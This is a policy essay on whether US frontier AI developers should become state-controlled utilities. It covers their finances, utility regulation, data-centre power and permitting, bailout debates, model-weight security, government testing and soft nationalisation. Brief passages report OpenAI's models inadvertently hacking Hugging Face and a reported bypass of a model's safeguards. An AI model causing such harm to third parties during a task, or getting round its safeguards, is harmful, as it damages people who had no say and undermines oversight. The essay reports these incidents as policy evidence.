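# Should US frontier AI developers become politicised utilities? State coordination against private-sector speed

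## What would make an AI developer a politicised utility?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States, and Congress has given no agency a general power to decide what those companies build, whom they serve or what they charge. The federal government has nonetheless gained more influence over them, first as a customer, then as a tester of new models, and in 2026 as an authority able to hold back a release. Both parties are divided over how far this should go. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Daniel Castro, Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to curb the companies and slow the technology, and another of pragmatists from both parties who want to speed its adoption.

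A politicised utility is a firm that the state treats as essential infrastructure, and whose prices, customers or products depend more on officials' discretion than on published rules. Opponents of more state control over AI developers fear that it would turn them into such firms. Supporters argue that data centres, security and a fair division of the profits need the state.

### The developers and their money

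A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current ability. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three in America, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI as a possible fourth. DeepMind can draw on a parent with more than $400 billion of annual revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to find their own money. They sell subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they charge other firms by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) to use the models in their own software. OpenAI's revenue was running above $25 billion a year by March 2026. Anthropic's went from about $4 billion in mid-2025 to $19 billion by early 2026, according to Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*. Both still spent more than they earned, and investors covered the gap. In February 2026 alone,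 OpenAI announced a $110 billion round and Anthropic a $30 billion one. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, in October 2025. Its nonprofit keeps a stake and the company depends heavily on Microsoft, as WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) points out.

By October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares to the public. According to press reports collected in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, it had committed to spend $518 billion or more on computing infrastructure over ten years, and could not cancel about 80 per cent of that. A company with about $400 billion in bills it cannot avoid would struggle to wait out a government order to stop selling its best product, however independent it is in law.

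### What a public utility is

Public utility regulation leaves a firm in private hands but sets its prices, controls entry to its market and obliges it to serve all customers. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a law professor's primer, shows that American lawmakers have applied such regulation to railways, telephones, pipelines and banks, and earlier to wharves, grain elevators and horseshoeing blacksmiths. Lawmakers never had a checklist and instead reasoned by family resemblance. A typical utility sells a service that many other activities need, in a market where competition works badly, either because one or a few firms can meet all demand most cheaply or because each new user makes the service more valuable to the rest.

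Kahn, in *The Economics of Regulation*, the standard economic treatment, describes how the system runs. An agency decides who may serve the market, fixes the price, sets conditions of service and imposes a duty to serve. Kahn calls the price rule the heart of it. In its classic American form, rate-of-return regulation, the agency lets the firm collect each year

R = C + r × B

where C is the firm's operating cost, including depreciation, B is the capital it has invested (the "rate base") and r is the permitted rate of profit. A power company with $10 billion invested, a permitted return of 9 per cent and $2 billion of yearly costs may collect $2.9 billion, and the agency divides that sum among its customers.

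AI developers set their own prices, and competition has pushed those prices down sharply. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in the first half of 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Utility rate-setting would also be awkward to apply to AI. A power station stays in the rate base for decades, while a frontier model may lose its lead within months, so a commission would have to guess the working life of a model that a competitor could make obsolete before the commission had set a price. Goldstein and Salib think price and quality rules would be the most harmful tools available, because developers fund the next model in the hope of a short period of high profit.

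Developers also have no duty to serve all customers, as an electricity company does. Anthropic released its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected technology companies and organisations that look after critical software. Applying the utility model here would reduce safety, because a strict duty to serve would force a developer to sell a dangerous capability to anyone who paid the tariff.

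Entry is open too, at least in law. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and computing power in 2017, yet two start-ups overtook it. Safety regulation could change this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules to pace the most advanced AI work. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would favour incumbents, because only rich firms could bear the burden of complying. Whatever Amodei's motives, the worry about entry has a precedent in utility regulation, where Kahn observed that commissions tended to license a firm once and then rely on it for decades.

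On regulation, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with the companies. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may volunteer their most cyber-capable models for government examination up to 30 days before release. Six AI and chip companies signed a non-binding commitment at the White House on 29 September. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as building a national structure to govern themselves.

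According to a Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for binding rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's, while OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a "lighter touch". Google proposes an industry-funded body supervised by a federal agency. Gondwe (2026) notes in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google wants this body to weigh speed to market in a global race as well as safety. Under that mandate, a regulator who asks for more time can look like an obstacle to the national interest.

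### Does the analogy hold anyway?

An industry can warrant utility regulation before it has any, as the railways did. One feature of AI that supports the comparison is customers' dependence on it. Moini notes that customers have already installed frontier models in operating systems, browsers, office software, medical records and the tools programmers use to build other software. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) bases its case on this dependence, which it likens to dependence on the electricity grid.

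Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. This cost structure produces natural monopolies, which are markets that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost of training has to be measured against the size of the market. They put GPT-4's training at about $100 million and GPT-5's at perhaps $1 billion, compared with about $5 billion to answer users' questions and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. Followers also pay much less than leaders. If the cost of training to a given standard halves every eight months, as they report from the research group Epoch AI, a $1 billion model costs about $125 million to match two years later.

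These figures somewhat overstate the case against natural monopoly, because the price of a training run leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the research that made the run possible. The persistence of three or four serious rivals is better evidence than any of the cost estimates. It is not conclusive, though, because Sitaraman's category of utilities includes markets that a few firms serve most cheaply, and a market with three or four firms could fit that description.

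The case for utility regulation looks stronger for cloud computing than for the models that run on it. With its huge data centres and slow-moving assets, cloud computing is more like a railway than a model is. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, treats the two as separate layers of the industry, along with chips and applications. The draft by Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) listed what utility law could contribute: keeping a company out of neighbouring layers, equal treatment of customers, rate rules, interoperability and licences. But as Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* concedes, nobody has successfully brought a new industry under public utility law for decades. The obstacle is more political than constitutional, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) that price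 control is not limited to a special class of business.

The utility model still fits AI developers poorly in two ways. First, developers sell across borders, and a commission in Washington is not accountable to their foreign customers. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, accepts the utility label for this kind of company and concludes that regulation would have to rest on treaties between states. The second and harder problem is the pace of change. Kahn thought commissions were least competent to judge whether a service was improving as fast as it should, and had to leave innovation to the company. That weakness is tolerable in electricity but more serious in AI, where improvement is most of what customers pay for.

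### Rules and discretion

A firm can be a utility without being politicised. In November 1968 the Florida Public Service Commission considered United Telephone's request to raise local rates. The company's service was poor, and its earnings of 3.15 per cent were too low to pay for repairs. It had finished 64 per cent of a three-year improvement programme, so the commission allowed 64 per cent of the increase. Officials controlled the company's income closely, but they published their finding, arithmetic and reason, so the company knew what to do to get the rest.

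In June 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, over a reported way round its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that officials gave no evidence or specifics, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Anthropic was not a utility, but on that occasion it was more exposed to officials' judgement than United Telephone had been.

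Officials have electoral reasons to use such discretion. Roark's *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership* cites an NBC exit poll from the 2026 elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. It also reports that voters chose tighter limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Roark is arguing for a Democratic programme, but either party would be tempted to act on numbers like these. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the Trump administration's many interventions in companies as a single evolving pattern, which has drawn protests from both the libertarian Republican Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

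### A ladder of state involvement

Owning a company normally combines control rights, the power to decide what the company does, with cash-flow rights, the right to a share of its profits. A government can take either without the other.

| The state as | What it does | Who holds control rights | Who holds cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys access to models | The company, within its contracts | Private shareholders |
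| Subsidiser | Gives money, land, power or priority for chips | The company, within the conditions of the aid | Private shareholders, while taxpayers bear some of the cost |
| Tester | Examines models before release | The company, which may release regardless | Private shareholders |
| Part-owner | Holds shares | Shared, according to the votes the shares carry | Shared, in proportion to the stake |
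| Gatekeeper of releases | Permits, delays or restricts a model | Officials for the release, the company for the rest | Private shareholders, who also pay for delay |
| Owner | Holds the whole company | The state | The state |

Forms of state involvement differ in how much control and how much profit they give the government. A government acting as gatekeeper controls a developer's most valuable decision but takes none of its profit, while one that owns part of the company may share the profit without controlling that decision. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends small public stakes, held in a separate fund with limited voting rights, so that citizens would receive returns without politicians running the company. A golden share gives the government a veto over named decisions with little or no financial stake. The US government took a 10 per cent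 stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and officials held preliminary talks in June 2026 about shares in AI companies, according to a Reuters column in The Sun Daily, *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026).

The low rungs can also give the state more control than the table shows. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists access to energy and computing among the ways a state strengthens AI firms, and blocking that access among the ways it weakens them. Officials can use a subsidy as a veto if they can withdraw it at will. They can use a contract the same way. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military uses of its models began with a contract, which is on the bottom rung.

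### Nationalisation, hard and soft

Strictly, nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of a company. Soft nationalisation means that the state gains control through contracts, permits, export rules, part-ownership or pressure, without taking the company over. Cheng and Katzke set out the idea in 2024 as an alternative to forecasts of a new Manhattan Project. They expected Washington to leave the developers in private hands, because it would fear damaging the American lead and because the companies' size and legal defences would make a takeover very hard. Instead, they expected national security worries to lead officials to adopt one control after another. They listed thirteen sets of possible controls, including early access to models, limits on customers, security clearances for staff, caps on computing, seats on boards and state shareholdings.

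Just over two years later, much of the milder half has come about. Developers do classified work, the government sees some models before the public does, and it has restricted a release. Shareholding is under discussion. The intrusive half has not come about. Washington has put no representatives on the developers' boards, chosen none of their executives and required no permit for a training run. The government also gave up one lever in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required developers to report safety tests.

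Cheng and Katzke foresaw more government control, but the process has been less orderly than in their illustrative scenarios, where the government responds to a foreign or technological shock with a considered package of measures. The Fable 5 restriction followed a warning that reportedly came from Amazon's cloud business, and The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision together. It predicts that further control will come more from responses to crises than from legislation.

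The concept of soft nationalisation is loose. If it covers ordinary contracts and inspections, most American industries are already softly nationalised, and a forecast of it could hardly be wrong. The term is useful only where officials make decisions that the company would otherwise make itself. By that standard, the restriction on Fable 5 qualifies, but the voluntary testing of 2026 does not, as long as developers can really decline it.

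### What control buys and what it risks

The argument for more state control starts from things that no single firm will provide. A developer that delays a model for further safety tests loses customers to its rivals, while the public gets most of the benefit. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect companies under this pressure to spend too little on safety, and they class threats to national security and democratic stability among the harms that markets handle poorly. A government can require every developer to run the same tests, so that careful developers aren't put at a disadvantage. It can also pass on warnings that competitors would keep to themselves.

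Adam Thierer takes the libertarian position that the state should enforce existing law, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise let companies build without asking permission. This appeals because it gives officials less power to misuse. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block a harmless one because its developer has displeased the White House, or leave it waiting because nobody will lose a job over a late approval. Customers notice when approval depends on political favour rather than rules. The Cairo Review warns that each new power over releases makes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, more attractive. This is especially true of Chinese models, which buyers think are safer from sudden decisions in Washington.

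## Do developers need the state to build data centres and power plants?

Supporters of state involvement also argue that a developer can raise tens of billions of dollars and still be unable to run its chips, because money alone does not secure the power, land and permits it needs.

### From chips to power stations

Training and running a frontier model takes specialised chips, a building to house and cool them, a grid connection and power stations to supply the electricity. Local officials have the least influence over the supply of chips, which developers order from Nvidia and other designers or rent from cloud companies. The building needs land, zoning consent and environmental permits. A utility or regional grid operator provides the connection, under rules that state commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approve. A new gas plant needs a pipeline and an air-pollution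 permit.

Companies measure data centres in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb in WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Heffernan (2026) reports in *SpaceX* that SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, had 1.4 GW of AI computing in June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Meta had 1.6 GW running at one site in Louisiana. Google's parent Alphabet planned to spend at least $195 billion on data centres and related technology in 2026, according to ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*.

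Power infrastructure holds builders up, though it is among the cheapest parts of a project. A campus planned for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, could cost more than $500 billion, while its new gas plants and transmission lines come to about $37 billion. SpaceX built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days, but a grid connection can take years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*.

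### The coordination argument

Suppose a transmission line costs $4 billion and four builders would each gain $1.5 billion from it. Together they would gain $6 billion, so the line is worth building, but any one of them would lose $2.5 billion by paying for it alone. Each does better if another pays, and if all four wait, nobody builds the line. A regulator can solve this by approving the line and dividing its cost among the users.

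Even a builder willing to pay for a whole transmission line has to route it through several states and many properties, and a state can refuse a permit for a line that mostly helps its neighbour. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, cited the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years to complete. He also wrote that waits for critical electrical equipment exceed two years, and he asked for stronger federal power to overcome state permitting barriers.

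Grid planners also struggle to tell which projects are real. A developer can ask several utilities for power but build in only one place, so a planner who believed every request would build far too much. FERC listed speculative and duplicate requests among its reasons for acting in June 2026, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

The cost-sharing problem is weakest for the largest projects, because rich developers can fund their own infrastructure, though they still need the state's permission. At the Ohio campus the developer, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission itself. A customer that large gains enough from a transmission line to pay for all of it. Other developers generate their own power. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, the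 company has 89 gas turbines at its second Memphis complex, with a capacity of about 2.5 GW. Emissions rules will eventually limit SpaceX to roughly half of that, and it runs the extra turbines under a temporary agreement with Mississippi that ends in July 2027.

### What Washington has arranged

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres, at the White House in January 2025. They promised up to $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion in the first phase. By October 2025 Lehane counted six sites with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity. In August 2026 Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* listed the Abilene campus first among active Texas data-centre projects worth a total of $89.5 billion.

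The New Mexico site has had more trouble. Oracle, its main tenant, sent the developers a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from its obligations when events are outside its control. The Vietnamese article *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt* (October 2026) reports that Oracle cited power supply and official approvals, and that lenders were trading an $18 billion loan for the project at a discount. Oracle has since said that construction is moving quickly. Both accounts can be true, because construction can go ahead before the power supply is approved.

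The federal government's most direct help is land. In 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centres and chose four to start with. It picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion, 1.8 GW campus at one of the four, a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The campus is due for completion in 2031, but state regulators must still approve the power agreement. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency, NNSA, has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data centre with its own power generation.

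The Ohio campus, on the site of another former uranium plant, is further along. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land there to an SB Energy affiliate, and Japan agreed to put $33.3 billion into gas generation as part of a trade deal. In August OpenAI leased about 8 GW for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028, largely over existing power lines. The rest depends on new plants, permits and financing.

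On 18 June 2026, FERC tried to speed up grid connections by ordering the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their rules for large new customers, defined as single sites drawing 50 megawatts or more. It aims to have requests handled within 90 days and to make these customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted.

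In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of a plan from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 67 million people in 13 states. PJM wanted to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Federal regulators, state commissions and grid operators can block one another on electricity, while the argument for coordination tends to treat the state as a single actor.

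The White House has relied on promises to settle who pays. Companies including Amazon and Google signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to cover the cost of their own power and grid connections. In Ohio, SB Energy has agreed to pay for the new plants and lines whether or not it uses the electricity. Shapero notes in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* that the pledge is not legally binding. A household's protection from these costs therefore depends on the contract or tariff that its state regulator approves.

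### Local opposition

Federal help does not mean local consent. A Bowling Green State University poll, quoted in WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, found that 75 per cent of likely Ohio voters would oppose a data centre in their community. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a limit of 25 megawatts per site, and the Pike County campus would need about 320 times that. In New Mexico, residents and environmental groups objected to gas turbines and diesel generators, so the builders switched to fuel cells, which still need gas, pipelines and permits of their own.

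Developers have responded with money and commitments. OpenAI and SB Energy have each promised $40 million for the community around the Ohio site. In November 2026, days after the local votes to restrict data centres, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity for the campuses it owns and operates, to publish their water and power use, and to stop relying on non-disclosure agreements. It also asked state commissions to make every large customer pay the costs it adds to the grid. That request deserves some credit, since a binding rule would require OpenAI, as well as its rivals, to pay those costs.

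### The "backstop" dispute

In November 2025 the debate shifted from permits to financing. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if the company could not, so lenders would accept a lower interest rate.

Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing in a post quoted by Dataconomy (2025) that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied on 6 November that there would be no federal bailout, because America had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace one that failed. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Officials told reporters that the idea was not under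 consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

OpenAI was still asking for public money in other forms. Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. He also wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of transformers and other grid equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) notes that OpenAI was not asking Washington to underwrite its own projects, but would have benefited from the subsidies.

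Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy until a rescue became unavoidable. She was right about the tax credit, which would have gone directly to data centres, but she overstated her case on the loan guarantees, which in Lehane's letter were meant for manufacturers rather than for OpenAI's data centres.

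### Funding in late 2026 and the case for a rescue

OpenAI found its backstop in the private sector. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to support the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion of the loss in value if OpenAI abandons the lease, nobody replaces it and SB Energy has to sell. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 17 November, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026).

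This deal is good evidence that a large project can borrow without a public guarantee. Its weakness is that Nvidia would probably have to pay when demand for AI had fallen and its own sales were falling too.

By then investors had become more cautious. Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its autumn fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion and delayed its public offering, although those who did invest valued it at $1.25 trillion. Lenders worried more about the companies that build for the developers. The cloud provider CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt, and insuring $100 of it against default cost roughly $13 a year, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*.

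Horowitz opposes a bailout, but the deals he cites are the best argument for one. He cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which suppliers invest in customers that then buy from them. These deals involve about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. A default by one large customer could therefore hurt its suppliers, their lenders and its rivals at the same time. Sacks replies that other companies will replace a failed one, but this argument is weaker when they share its suppliers and creditors.

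Even so, contagion is a reason to protect the financial system, which regulators can do without rescuing a particular developer's shareholders. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks because failure is normal in the technology industry. A promised rescue would also weaken a developer's incentive to control its costs, a problem economists call the soft budget constraint. In late 2026 OpenAI could still raise billions at a record valuation, so the case for rescuing it was weak.

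Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* argues that a "covert bailout" has already begun, using the term for looser rules and tax relief that prop up an industry without paying it directly. Its main target is a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026. The term doesn't fit faster permits very well, because investors still bear the loss if a data centre stands empty. The paper also reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled it would exempt some data-centre debt from key requirements. The term fits that better, because the exemption would make it easier to pass the risk to other people.

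### Help for every builder and help for one

FERC's connection rules apply to any customer above a published size. State tax exemptions work in a similar way, so officials cannot use them to reward friends. Their main danger is that they waste public money. Texas expected its sales-tax break for data centres to cost $14.6 million over the 2014–15 budget and now expects it to cost $3.3 billion over the next two-year budget, according to Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar*. Virginia's auditor estimated in November 2026 that the state recovers 22 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up. Its earlier estimate was 48 cents, and much of the fall comes from a new assumption that only about half of the industry came to the state because of the tax break.

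The Ohio campus gave officials that opportunity. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the US government owns the electricity for the site and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each approached him, and OpenAI signed the lease three weeks later. OpenAI may have made the best offer, but without published criteria or bids, a losing company cannot check. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Secretary before the next site comes up.

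An Energy Department official said in October that the Ohio project involved no public dollars. That is hard to accept in full given Smith's account, in which the government pays SB Energy a fee to run the power plant. The government also shares the proceeds of power sales with Japan, and will take 90 per cent once Japan has recovered its investment. It will therefore earn more if the campus stays busy, which gives it a financial interest in OpenAI's survival that it does not have in Anthropic's.

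Officials' own investments complicate both kinds of help. ProPublica found that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who promotes data centres on public land, holds between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies. It also found that 380 Trump appointees or their spouses have financial ties to Nvidia. Burgum's department says he has met his ethics obligations and that any suggestion of personal motives is false. Holdings spread across the industry could bias an official towards building more data centres under any scheme, while a stake in one company matters most when that official can choose who gets the site.

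## Do developers need the state for security?

Rich developers can pay for their own power stations, but none of them runs a counter-intelligence service. Supporters of a larger state role argue that a company cannot protect its models from foreign spies by itself, that only the government holds the secrets needed to test for some dangers, and that competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. All three are good arguments for government help, but much weaker arguments for putting officials in charge of the companies.

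### Guarding the weights

A trained model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want them. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training its Gemini Ultra model. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would avoid that cost and could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

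Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a study that the security firm's chief executive co-wrote. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to reach the weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
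| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the same state hackers |

Developers do not publish an audited security level. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, says that researchers have sometimes kept model weights on their own laptops. Anthropic's security rules of May 2025, roughly equivalent to level 3, aimed to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies but not state programmes that target the company specifically. Security has probably improved since then, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls for reaching level 5, gives 2028 or 2029 as its target, which suggests that no developer has reached that level yet. The standard concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare.

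Money alone will not close the gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would help most. The most important item on their list was a national policy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. A company cannot impose sanctions or expel diplomats, and American law forbids it to hack back. The paper also calls for the government to share classified intelligence about attackers, adapt its vetting of staff and pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and would profit from some of the recommendations, though it does not sell deterrence.

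State custody does not guarantee security, even at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. North Korean hackers then built one of them into WannaCry, a worm that disabled hospital computers in Britain.

Spies might also want algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training work, which a later RAND report examines. These are much harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. More secure storage would do little to stop an engineer from taking these insights to a new job.

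None of this requires the state to own a developer. Private defence contractors already guard classified designs under government rules. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the top level. Washington could pay for much of that work inside private companies.

### What only the government can test

A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon can ask the model questions, but its staff cannot reliably grade the answers because the most important facts are classified. Government scientists can grade them. Intelligence agencies may also know which software flaws a foreign service is exploiting, and can check whether a new model finds the same ones.

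The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the job of organising such tests. MeriTalk reports that CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This can help testers find dangerous abilities that safeguards would hide from them but a determined attacker could still reach.

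In October 2026 the centre and the data company Scale AI also produced a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it.

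The centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is weaker than its agreements suggest. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre then stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will alter or bury its results.

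A test result without a sign-off is also less useful than it sounds. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that early access mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming. On that view, the government learns about a model's offensive uses, which it would want to keep private anyway, but does not certify that the model is safe. This seems right for 2026, and it supports giving government testers early access but not a veto.

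### Safety that nobody wants to pay for

The third argument, which does not depend on spies or secrets, is that developers may release models too early because they bear only part of the expected harm. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $300 million in sales and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which $100 million would fall on the developer. Delaying would leave the developer $200 million worse off, so it releases the model. The public as a whole would be at least $700 million better off with the delay, and probably more, because customers who leave usually buy from a rival.

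In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Hugging Face bore the consequences, though it had no say in how carefully OpenAI monitored its models.

Customers cannot always discipline a careless developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally first, and may have reason to keep some of them there permanently. An AI that speeds up AI research helps its owner build a better AI, and selling access would share that advantage with competitors. The public would then bear the risks of a model it could not see.

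Anthropic has called for binding rules since at least March 2025, when it told the White House that companies should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing the most advanced AI development.

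This argument supports a rule that binds every developer, or legal liability that makes each pay for the harm it causes. It supports a state-run project less strongly, because governments race too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off the first signing of his order on model testing because he did not want to slow innovation, and that the White House was pressing ahead because it believed America must outpace China. Officials in charge of a developer would face the same temptation to skip the extra month.

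### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these arguments into one forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, and developers were turning chatbots into agents that could work on their own. Based on these trends, he thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Many copies of such a model could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and produce AI far beyond human ability by about 2030.

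At that point, he argued, the weights would matter as much to national power as nuclear weapons, while the companies guarding them had the security of ordinary start-ups. He expected China to steal what it needed. He thought no start-up could manage that situation, so he expected Washington to create some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. It could work without a formal takeover, much like the Pentagon's dealings with defence contractors, with a core research team in a secure facility.

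His forecast of construction has held up well. He expected training sites of about one gigawatt in 2026, and Meta had a larger one running that year. His timetable for capabilities also looks much more plausible than it did in 2024, now that models are finding mathematical weaknesses in working encryption. His 2027 date for automated researchers has not yet passed.

The political steps have only partly matched Aschenbrenner's forecast. National security officials became involved about when he expected, and Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force on "super intelligence". But by December 2026 several rival companies still ran their own research with their own money, and Washington had no project to merge them. One could still begin by the date he gave. His argument is weaker where he infers that the state should gather the work into a single effort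 because no start-up could cope alone. The state can also protect and test several companies without merging them.

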